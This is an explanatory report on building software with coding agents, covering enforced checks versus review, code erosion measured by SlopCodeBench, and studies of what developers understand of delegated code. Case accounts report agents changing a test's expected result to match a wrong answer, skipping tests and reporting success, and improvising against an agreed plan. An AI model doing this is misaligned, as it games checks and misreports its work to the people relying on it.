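Agents can also automate the repairs. In a note from 28 May, the professor described a fault that needed the same mechanical change in many places. He had Claude write a program that analysed the code and made the changes, instead of having agents edit each place. He estimated that this saved about a day of steady work by the agents. Writing such a program was much harder for Claude than writing or analysing code, and the professor had to come up with the idea himself.

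But not every rule can become a check. A program can verify that each picture on a slide has a description, but it can't easily tell whether the description would help a blind student. The professor's users found this kind of problem in some documents, which had lost part of their meaning but passed the standard accessibility checkers every time. In response, he built a stricter validation system based on the published standard.

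### Can enforced rules replace review?

Davis and colleagues argue that fast work with agents is sustainable only if it relies on rules built into the engineering environment instead of human review. Their case shows that one person can build and release a large working system this way. It is less clear whether the rules can do everything that review does.

The evidence comes from one expert, who also helped to analyse his own work. With 16 years of experience, he may have avoided many failures without noticing. He may also have remembered the project as tidier than it was. The researchers point out that he wrote the notes during the work, and that the repository independently records what changed. A second researcher classified ten of the notes without seeing his labels and agreed on the main type in all ten. This makes it less likely that he invented the pattern, but it doesn't show that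 someone else would have succeeded. Davis and colleagues leave open whether people with less experience could do the same.

They also had no comparison group. Nobody built the same system with ordinary review, or with the same agents and fewer checks, and the researchers did not estimate how much the checks improved quality. One person could not have done ordinary review at this speed, but the professor could have worked more slowly, or a small team could have shared the reading. The researchers predict, but have not yet tested, that as agents get faster, more defects will get past teams that rely on review but not past teams that rely on checks.

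The amount of supporting material is another concern, at about 2.75 times the production code. Tests and similar checks that run the program account for 405,000 lines and documentation for 247,000, and any careful project needs both. The other 510,000 lines, or about 1.2 for every line of the product, consist of tools, machinery for running agents, and checks that analyse the code. Agents wrote this material with little effort, but someone has to keep it working, and the professor had not read most of it either. Bad code can pass a faulty check for months, so the designer should try each check on deliberately broken code, as with any test.

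The strongest objection is that the rules cover only failures someone has already seen or expected. The professor accepted work that showed no sign of failure, so a silent fault could stay in the program indefinitely. Davis and colleagues agree that new kinds of failure keep appearing. The professor applied what he had learned to two later projects, of 50,000 and 36,000 lines. He progressed faster at the start, but both projects still produced failures that his existing rules didn't cover.

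Human review also misses mistakes, and an automated check is better at catching the hundredth instance of a known one, because reviewers get bored. But a person reading the code may notice a mistake nobody has thought of, such as a cancelled lesson that stays on the coach's printed list. On this evidence, enforced rules can replace most of the reading that people do to catch repeated mistakes, but much less of the reading that reveals new ones.

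The method also requires the authority to change the system and its checks. The professor could change any part of either, but an employee may need permission from another team. Without it, the employee can only repair each failure as it appears.

His attention was also limited. Although he read almost no code, the work was still demanding because he had to interpret the failures and decide what to change. He reported physical strain from long sessions and said that obsessive use of the tools had harmed his personal relationships.

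### Choosing which corrections to automate

For the booking program, the designer can use a rough calculation to decide whether to automate a correction. If correcting a duplicated fee calculation takes 15 minutes and building a reliable check takes 40, the check saves time once it has prevented three more corrections. If a missed fault would charge 300 members the wrong amount, the check may be worth building after the first failure. A check that often rejects good code slows down every change, and agents may learn from examples in the repository to write awkward code that gets past it.

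It makes sense to correct a minor mistake once and see whether it returns. A preference that depends on taste, such as how friendly a cancellation message should sound, can stay in the instruction file. The designer should enforce a rule automatically when a program can recognise violations and the mistake is either frequent or serious.

Even with good checks, the designer can set aside an hour a week to read a few randomly chosen changes as well as the risky ones, because the designer's idea of what is risky may be wrong. If the designer reads five a week for six weeks and finds no serious fault in those 30 changes, up to about 10% of all changes could still contain one, at 95% confidence, even if the designer overlooked nothing. The sample therefore can't establish that the unread code is sound, but it may turn up a kind of mistake that the checks miss.

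## How the structure of the code decays over many rounds

A designer can find nothing wrong with any individual change and still notice that each new request takes longer than the last. One possible cause is *structural erosion*, the gradual worsening of a program's internal organisation as changes accumulate, even while its tests pass. In an eroded program, a small request requires edits in many places, or in one function so tangled that the effects of an edit are hard to predict.

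Erosion is easy to confuse with other faults:

- A *bug* makes the program do the wrong thing now. Erosion makes the next change harder, while the program may still do everything right.
- *Technical debt* is programmers' name for any shortcut that makes later work more expensive. A single decision can create it, such as storing only the start time of each booking. Erosion adds to the debt through many changes, none of which looks like a shortcut.
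- *Untidy style* includes odd spacing and inconsistent names. A formatting tool can correct the spacing in a second, but the next request will still affect just as many parts of the program.

### One discount in three places

Suppose the booking program has no check on where code may calculate prices. In week one, the club gives annual members 20% off the £10 court fee, and the agent adds a line to the booking form:

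`if member.annual: fee = fee * 0.8`

In week two, the treasurer notices that the monthly report still uses full prices. The report adds up each member's hours and multiplies the total by the court fee, so in a new session the agent multiplies by 0.8 there too. In week three, the coach asks for the discount to apply to the court but not the coaching, and the agent writes the discount a third time in the code for lessons. Each change is small and correct, and each has a test that passes.

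In week four, the club raises the discount to 30% on weekday mornings. If all prices came from one function, the agent would add one condition and one test. Instead, it has to find three copies of the price calculation. The report doesn't use start times, so the agent has to rebuild it before it can apply the new rule.

If the agent overlooks the report, the test from week two still checks for 20% and passes. The report then counts £8 for each weekday morning court, although the member paid £7. In a month with 80 such bookings, the treasurer's total is £80 too high.

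### How SlopCodeBench measures decay

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work. The benchmark first appeared in March 2026, and its revised version has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. An agent builds the first stage from nothing, then extends its own code as new requirements arrive. Every stage is a new session in which the agent gets only the new requirement and its existing code, and never sees the tests. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design and build on it in later stages.

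In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches program code. The first stage covers only Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the tool has to rework much of it to support the other languages.

The erosion score uses *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of points where a function's code can branch. Each function *f* gets a "mass" based on its complexity and its number of source lines (SLOC):

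mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10:

Erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines, and one pricing function with a complexity of 12 and 64 lines. Each small function has a mass of 12 and the pricing function has a mass of 96, so erosion is 96/216, or 0.44. If the agent adds a discount to the pricing function with 3 more branches and 17 more lines, erosion rises to 0.53. If it instead puts the discount in a new function with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines, erosion falls to 0.42.

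The second score is for code that is longer than it needs to be:

Verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to find the wasteful patterns. Both scores would mostly miss the erosion from the club's discount, because each copy adds only one branch to a different function and may be too short to count as a duplicate.

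### What happened to the agents' code

No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. The table shows eight of the 15 models. To pass a stage in full, the code must also pass the tests of all earlier stages.

| | Stages passed in full | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
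| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 473 human projects | not tested | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. From the first stage to the last, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the cost of a stage more than doubled.

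For example, as Opus 4.7 worked on a program called forge over eight stages, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first the function used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the end, Opus had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options instead of a shared function to handle them all.

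For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored up to 30 commits from each of 473 Python projects on GitHub. The agents' code was on average twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human code. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, but by much less at each step. These steps are not equivalent, since an agent adds a whole feature at each step and a commit may be a one-line fix. Many of the human projects were also large and long established, while the agents wrote small programs from scratch. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the agents' code was more eroded and verbose, but weak evidence of exactly how much faster it eroded.

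It is also unclear how much harm the measured erosion does. A program's erosion had a correlation of −0.02 with the pass rate at its next stage and 0.17 with that stage's cost. The number of lines of code predicted both better, at −0.21 and 0.50. The benchmark has shown that agents' code gets more tangled but has not yet shown that this makes them fail, though eight stages may be too few for the damage to appear.

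### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as writing needless code, and the "plan-first" prompt makes the agent write a plan before any code.

| Model | Erosion: plain, anti-slop, plan-first | Stages passed in full: plain, anti-slop, plan-first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64, 0.42, 0.55 | 11.2%, 11.2%, 8.2% |
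| GPT 5.4 | 0.51, 0.28, 0.39 | 10.7%, 9.2%, 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49, 0.21, 0.29 | 14.8%, 9.2%, 8.2% |

Both prompts made the code less eroded from the start, but it usually kept decaying at about the same rate. They raised costs by 12% on average. They also seem to have made the programs slightly less correct, though most of the differences in correctness were only a few stages out of 196. The drop for GPT 5.5 was larger, from 29 stages to 18 with the anti-slop prompt.

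### Newer models

The company Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard with more recent results. The leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, does not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, but it includes their immediate predecessors.

| Model and effort setting | Stages passed in full | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
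| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 | $0.91 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |

The best result is only three stages better than GPT 5.5's, which is surprising given how much models have improved at other work. Verbosity has fallen a lot, and one run of GPT-6 Astra was less verbose than the human average. Erosion has improved much less. Letting a model think for longer seems to reduce erosion, but it costs three or four times as much.

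The verbosity scores may not be comparable with the human average, because the leaderboard lists 205 kinds of wasteful pattern and the paper had 137 rules. The leaderboard also doesn't show which prompt each run used. Some older entries match the runs with quality prompts, so a low erosion score could partly reflect the prompt.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar effects in real projects. It matched 806 open-source GitHub projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file. It took the date of the file as the date of adoption and compared how the two groups changed over the same months, so that trends affecting all projects would cancel out.

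In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, lines added rose by 29%, with no clear change in the number of commits. The decline in quality lasted longer. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, while duplication showed no clear change. Much of this came from the programs' growth, but among projects with similar growth, those with Cursor were still about 9% more complex.

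He and colleagues estimate that added complexity slows later work. But complexity would have had to rise roughly threefold to cancel the early gain in speed, so they think many developers probably stopped using Cursor. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor files, projects kept some of the gain.

Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and its agent mode became the default only in February 2025. The data end in August 2025, before Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out, so the finding that the speed gain fades is probably out of date. The rise in complexity has held up better, since a 2026 study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found a similar increase in complexity after projects adopted agents.

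### Accounts from people who tried it

In July 2025 the start-up HumanLayer stopped reading the code its agents wrote. *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (Horthy, 2026), a talk by the company's chief executive, reports that a fault eventually appeared that no prompt could get an agent to fix. The site was down, and people had to search through code they had stopped reading three months before.

Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* adds that the team had left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. After three or four months, the program had 30,000 to 40,000 lines. Four processes at its centre exchanged messages in several ways, and HumanLayer abandoned the whole program.

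HumanLayer now sells software that helps engineers stay in control of agents, so Horthy has a commercial interest in this story. The agents of July 2025 were also much weaker than today's. Horthy has since run newer models on 30 stages of SlopCodeBench. Fable and Sol each passed 10, and two runs of Kimi K3 passed 8 and 7. Defects accumulated in every run. Horthy considers the sample too small to rank the models.

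*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a post on New York University's computer science website, describes the same problem. Its author spent about 15 hours a day working with agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, on a Python program that analyses code in a specialised language. The author compares the agent to an engineer in "close the issue" mode, who looks for the smallest patch that passes the current tests and doesn't revisit the design.

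The program had to tell variables from theorems, and the agent tried to do this with text patterns. When these failed, it added cruder rules, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. When asked for the root cause of a bug, the agent could often name it, but then said that fixing it would be a lot of work and patched the symptom. The author warns that 2,000 lines can build up before anyone realises that most of them duplicate existing code. Yet when the author outlined a better design, the agent built it efficiently. The author still thought the agents saved time, estimating that the project would have taken about a month without them.

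Newer models can behave in the same way. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher describes leaving GPT-6 Astra alone for 35 hours to build a new version of Python. The model used about four billion tokens and produced nothing of value. Some of its tests had almost no spacing. A formatter can fix that, but not the code that stored its parts as numbered items in a list, which only someone who knew what items 6 and 8 were could follow. This was an unsupervised weekend experiment, but Ronacher has met similar problems in ordinary work with the model.

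Others report success with unread code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the software company StrongDM whose rules forbid people to write or review code. In a passage that Willison quotes, the team says that long agent runs had begun to "compound correctness rather than error" by late 2024. This claim is about correct behaviour, and code can behave correctly while its structure decays, as it did with the tennis club's three discounts.

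### Why it happens

Horthy blames the way companies train coding models, which rewards passing tests. A model attempts a problem many times, a program runs hidden tests on each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that passes more likely. A solution that copies a rule for the fourth time gets the same reward as one that puts the rule in a shared function. The copy causes problems months later, too late to affect the reward for the edit. Ronacher suspects something similar of Astra.

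*Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this, from a benchmark that also judges design. GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks, but only 15.9% in a way that met the standards for taste and design. Fable 5 solved fewer, 46.5%, but met the standards on 29.1%. Writing working code and designing it well therefore seem to be partly separate skills. This fits Horthy's explanation but doesn't prove it, because companies publish little about what they reward.

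An agent can easily duplicate code that is already in a file it hasn't opened, but this can't explain all the duplication. In forge, all seven pairs of branches were in the same function, so the agent could have seen the earlier pairs when it added each new one.

Agents are reluctant to restructure or delete code. Orlanski calls them "exceptionally lazy" about extending their own programs because they don't reorganise the code when they should, and the New York University account describes the same behaviour. The reason for this well-documented behaviour is less clear, but it could be training or caution about breaking something that works.

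**Not knowing what comes next.** PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* argues that agents design badly because they know too little about who uses the product and how. If the agent had known that the club was thinking about morning prices, it might have kept start times in the report. PostHog doesn't test this idea, and it sells tools that supply such information.

Agents also copy bad code that is already there, as OpenAI's team found, and Horthy considers this the reason that decay speeds up.

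### What can slow the decay

*Refactoring* means reorganising code without changing what it does. He et al. suggest refactoring whenever measures of quality cross a threshold, though they did not test this. In the booking program, a good time to refactor would be week two, when the second copy of the discount rule appears. The designer asks the agent to move the rule into one function in a separate commit, without changing any tests. If a test then fails, the agent has changed the program's behaviour.

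When a score threshold is the only check, it is easy to meet without improving the code. Splitting the pricing function from the earlier example into two halves, each with a complexity of 6, would cut the erosion score from 0.44 to zero, even if neither half made sense without the other.

Enforced boundaries take effect earlier. A deterministic check that allows only `billing/fees.py` to calculate prices would have rejected the booking form's discount in week one. Participants in the discussion led by van Heesch and colleagues broadly agreed that deciding where such boundaries go remains a job for people.

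The third possibility is for a person to design the structure before the agent writes any code. At HumanLayer, small changes still go straight to an agent. For larger ones, people first agree on how the feature should behave, then on how the parts of the system fit together, and finally on the main functions and the calls between them. Horthy thinks most teams neglect that last step. Like Hoyt, one participant in the van Heesch discussion writes the first one or two features by hand.

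The New York University account supports this approach, since the agent did well once it had a design. In SlopCodeBench, the agents' own plans reduced erosion but didn't stop it from growing. Nobody seems to have measured whether a person's plan works better. Still, deciding where prices belong takes the booking designer ten minutes and makes the check and any later refactoring much easier.

### If rewriting is cheap

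Some programmers doubt that this decay still matters. They argue that if an agent can rebuild a program in a few hours, the designer can start again when changes become too slow. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes an extreme form of this view, in which "source code is the new assembly code" that nobody needs to inspect. Even Orlanski told Snorkel AI that with a bad enough program, "you're better off rewriting the entire thing from scratch".

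Suppose that decay makes each change take *d* minutes longer than the one before, and that a rewrite takes *R* minutes and resets the extra time to zero. With a rewrite after every *N* changes, decay and rewriting together add an average of about *dN*/2 + *R*/*N* minutes per change. This average is lowest when *N* = √(2*R*/*d*), where it equals √(2*Rd*) minutes.

| Time for a rewrite | Best interval, if *d* = 2 minutes | Average burden per change |
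|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 31 changes | 62 minutes |
| 4 hours | 15 changes | 31 minutes |
| 1 hour | 8 changes | 15 minutes |

Faster rewriting makes decay matter less, but because of the square root, cutting the rewrite time to a quarter only halves the burden. Slowing the decay by the same factor has the same effect, since *R* and *d* enter the formula in the same way.

*R* also has to include the time people spend confirming that the new program does everything the old one did. That time falls more slowly than the time needed to write code. The Bun port was fast because a large test suite already existed, and it kept much of the old structure because agents translated the code file by file. A rewrite meant to improve the structure can't follow the old code so closely. If nobody recorded why the coach needs ten minutes between lessons, the new version may leave the gap out.

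Starting again makes most sense for a prototype, which has no users or stored data. The booking program has 300 members with courts reserved for next week, and every rewrite has to move those bookings into the new version without losing any.

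## What the human has to know, and how that knowledge is lost

To move 300 members' bookings into a rewritten program, someone has to know which of the old data matters and what the result should look like. An agent can write the code that moves the data, but a person needs some knowledge to notice if the move goes wrong. There are four kinds of such knowledge, and many people have only one of them.

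*Subject knowledge* is knowledge of what the program is for, here tennis and this club. Suppose the agent asks whether members may book any court at any hour, and a designer who has never played there says yes. But courts five and six have no floodlights, so in October members start booking courts too dark to play on.

*Design knowledge* is knowing how to build software in general. When the week's bookings open at eight on Sunday morning, dozens of members try to book the same slot at once. The agent's code first checks whether the court is free and then saves the booking. The designer approves the code because every test passes. But two requests can both check the court before either booking is saved, and the court is then double-booked. A designer who knew about this kind of fault would have made the database reject the second booking.

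*Code knowledge* is knowledge of this particular program. For example, the designer asks the agent to delete the records of people who have left the club, without knowing that this also deletes their bookings. The treasurer's report calculates last year's income from those bookings, so the total drops after the club has already approved its accounts.

*Knowledge of the model* means knowing how it tends to err. Suppose the agent adds a rule that no two members may share an email address and reports that all tests pass, but it skipped one test because several married couples share an address. A designer who hasn't seen agents do this accepts the report without checking the number of skipped tests, and the couples can no longer log in.

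### Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions

The largest study of what users bring to this work is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026 in Claude Code, which Anthropic sells. It excludes automated runs and sessions in other companies' code editors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the transcripts, and no researcher read individual ones. The researchers compared some of the labels with automatic records, such as whether any lines of code had changed.

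The model listed the important decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This is close to the split that agent users told Ververs and colleagues they wanted.

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating applied only to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by stating exactly which rules a Python script must enforce.

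A session was a *judged success* if the model concluded from the transcript that the user had done what they set out to do. A *verified success* also needed at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. The researchers excluded the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal. They then compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group.

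| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5–7% of everyone else.

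Occupation made less difference. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because directing people is good practice for directing an agent, or because managers more often confirm that they got what they asked for.

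Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert instruction led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a typical novice instruction. But much of this gap arose because experts did different work. Among similar sessions, each step up the scale added 9% to the actions and 13% to the output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

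Anthropic concludes that success depends more on knowing a subject well than on being able to write code. The expertise rating is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it mixes all four kinds of knowledge. A user might give precise directions because they know tennis, or databases, or the file that contains the fault. The comparison of occupations is better evidence, but occupation doesn't reliably show whether someone can program, since a biologist who uses Claude Code may have been programming for years.

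The expertise rating and the outcome also come from the same transcript. When a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more often, which makes the user look less expert. And novices who never ask for tests or a commit leave less of the evidence needed to count a session as a verified success.

### What a session can show about a project

Anthropic did not follow projects from one session to the next, and it could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The session that produced the two-booking limit would have counted as a verified success, despite the problem with court closures.

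It is therefore hard to say how the differences between sessions add up over weeks. If a feature takes ten independent sessions, the chance that all ten at least partly succeed is 7% at the novices' rate of 77% per session, and 43% at a rate of 92%. But if a novice can repeat a failed session, the same gap adds only a few extra hours.

The study probably understates the value of design knowledge in particular, because the problems caused by a bad structure appear only in later sessions. Users also learn as they go, so someone who starts as a novice may be quite competent by week six.

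### What three experienced programmers contributed

Case reports describe decisions that such figures can't show. In Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project*, a maintainer describes replacing the engine that runs expressions in the project's own small languages. SkyWalking is a nine-year-old program that monitors other software and has hundreds of installations. The replacement changed about 77,000 lines in five weeks. The maintainer estimates that a senior engineer would normally have needed five to eight months.

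Before any agent wrote code, the maintainer decided what could change. All the internals could be replaced, but the syntax, the settings and the names of measurements had to stay identical because users' dashboards, alarms and scripts relied on them. An agent could have listed all these names from the code, but the code doesn't show which of them other people depend on.

The maintainer also had to know what kinds of mistakes the model made. When Claude found something that contradicted the plan, it improvised instead of stopping to ask. The maintainer learned to watch for this, cancel the task and correct the plan. Claude also sometimes changed a test's expected result to match its own wrong answer, which Codex caught when it reviewed the tests.

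A lot can depend on knowing what to ask for, as Ivan Velichko's account on iximiuz shows. Velichko, a programmer with more than 15 years' experience, added about 50,000 lines in a month to a teaching site that already had about 100,000, and Claude Code wrote most of the new code. One page needed a filter bar and a list that worked together from different places on the screen. Claude failed twice when Velichko described only the result. It finished the job in minutes after Velichko asked for a "composable", a standard way to share data between parts of a page in the Vue framework.

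In another case, Velichko lacked the necessary knowledge too. The site needed to store encrypted files with Google, and a fast, thorough test suite already existed. Claude Code and Codex both failed, and ChatGPT said that Google's service couldn't support the encryption. Velichko doubted this and, the next day, had Claude build a version without encryption and then add it, which took only a few small changes. The episode took a day. Velichko thinks someone who knew Google's storage could have directed the work in under an hour, though writing the code by hand would have taken a week.

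Claude wrote about 2,000 lines of code for an author profile page. The code worked but had around a dozen faults, one of which would have let an author's link run harmful code in visitors' browsers. Claude had also skipped the tests for a rule that nicknames must be unique, and reported success. When Velichko sent back every fault in one long message, Claude fixed almost none of them properly. It did well after Velichko undid the change and took the problems one at a time.

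Knowledge of users often comes from watching them. *What Building With Claude Actually Looks Like* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a week of building an app for fans of live music. Meiklejohn added a quicker way to post recordings after seeing someone give up on sharing one because it took too many steps. While using the app at a concert, Meiklejohn noticed that posts about the show were missing from the main feed, a fault that occurred only during shows. Another fault came from two features that Claude had built separately, each correct by itself.

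These accounts come from skilled programmers who were pleased with the results, and none compares their work with a beginner's. The failures Velichko reported involved Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex, and current models might not repeat them, but even a much better model would not have seen Meiklejohn's user give up.

### Naur's argument that a program is a theory

Long before coding agents, some programmers thought such knowledge mattered more than the code. The computer scientist Peter Naur made the best-known case for this in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), using a compiler as his main example.

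One team had written a good compiler, and a second team wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second team received the code, full documentation and personal advice from the first, but in several major cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure instead of using features that the documentation discussed at length. The first team spotted these mistakes at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the many additions to it had made it ineffective.

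Naur explains this with a notion of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs have to change, because the activities they serve change.
2. To make a change well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does.
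3. Nobody can reduce this kind of resemblance to rules, just as nobody can give rules for when two faces or two tunes are alike.
4. So documents can't contain everything that a good change requires.
5. The rest exists only in the minds of people who have the theory, and a program stays in good shape only while they control its changes.

Suppose the club asks for a waiting list. A place on the list is a booking that has no court yet, so it can use most of the existing code. Someone without the theory of the booking program may miss this and build a separate system with its own limits and emails.

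Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He calls rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advises a new team to throw the code away and solve the problem from scratch. Some people now recommend something similar when an agent's code deteriorates.

### Whether a model can hold the theory

The weak point in Naur's argument is the inference that documents can't fully convey a programmer's knowledge because no rules capture it. People learn to recognise faces from examples, without rules, and so do computer models. A language model that has processed a lot of code may well connect a waiting list with a booking, although nobody has written a rule for it. Naur's examples also show only that certain teams failed to learn enough from documents, not that every reader must.

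Recent papers disagree about what this means for agents. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) points out that an ordinary session doesn't change the model. On Naur's view, the model therefore can't learn a program's theory by working on it, so the programmer has to know the theory. But the paper also maintains that well-written prose can convey a theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues the opposite of Naur's position. Because agents keep nothing between sessions, it says, the theory has to exist outside anyone's mind, mainly in the code, where people can inspect and run it. That may be a good aim, but the fact that agents need the theory to be in the code doesn't mean it is.

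Naur says that a programmer with the theory can explain how the program corresponds to the world, say why each part is as it is, and fit in new demands. These abilities give a rough test of whether someone has the theory. With the code and a good file of decisions, an agent can do a lot of this within one session. It can explain that the coach needs ten minutes between lessons to move the ball machine, if somebody recorded the reason. It can't warn the designer that only some courts have floodlights, because everyone at the club knows which ones do and nobody thought to write it down. Naur says that only someone who understands the wider world can decide which parts of it the program should take into account.

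A model with good records can probably hold enough of the theory for many changes, though nobody seems to have measured this directly. For the rest, it needs a person who knows what the records leave out. That person can forget what they know, especially if someone else is writing the code.

### What people understand of code they delegated

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small piece of Java alone and another with a chat model. For a third task, they read only the description. The experimenter then secretly put four mistakes into each of the participant's own solutions and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to find mistakes.

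| Code | Mistakes found | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Working with a model therefore gave people some understanding, but less than writing the code themselves. It also cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. People who used the model searched the code more slowly, but at these rates they would have to search the same code about 20 times to lose the time they had saved. The rise in missed mistakes, from 11.5% to 20%, is more worrying. People also remembered less of the generated code, so the experiment may partly have measured memory instead of understanding.

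The differences were larger in an experiment with a coding agent. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the code or adapt the examples themselves. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. Then everyone answered questions about their own code:

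| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent group barely beat chance, which was 50%, on the question about recognising their own code. But the two groups did equally well on the questions about what a change would do, and knowing that matters more to a designer than recognising a line. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the questions about changes were too easy, or that people can follow how a page behaves without understanding its code.

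The students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' analysis, the agent group started from better code but understood it less, and the two effects cancelled out. The students knew they understood less with the agent but still preferred it.

Memory for the code may fade further with time. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment with 55 students. Students with AI scored 89% on their programming tasks, and those without it scored 69%. Right afterwards, 24% of the AI group couldn't recall any line of their own code, and 41% couldn't in a later test. In the other group, the share was 4% both times.

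Some experiments have found little or no loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025) gave students GitHub Copilot for work on existing code. The students performed better with it and understood the code about as well as without it. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 participants by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension. Both groups were small, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

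These experiments all involved small tasks and short periods. A designer who directs agents for six weeks may understand even less of the code, because there is so much of it, or may understand the program better after repeatedly testing it and answering questions about it. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

### Learning while an agent does the work

A designer may also fail to acquire general skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without a chat assistant. All knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

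According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group was only about two minutes faster, a difference that could have been chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into more errors, and having to fix them probably taught them something.

Results varied widely with how people used the assistant:

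| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

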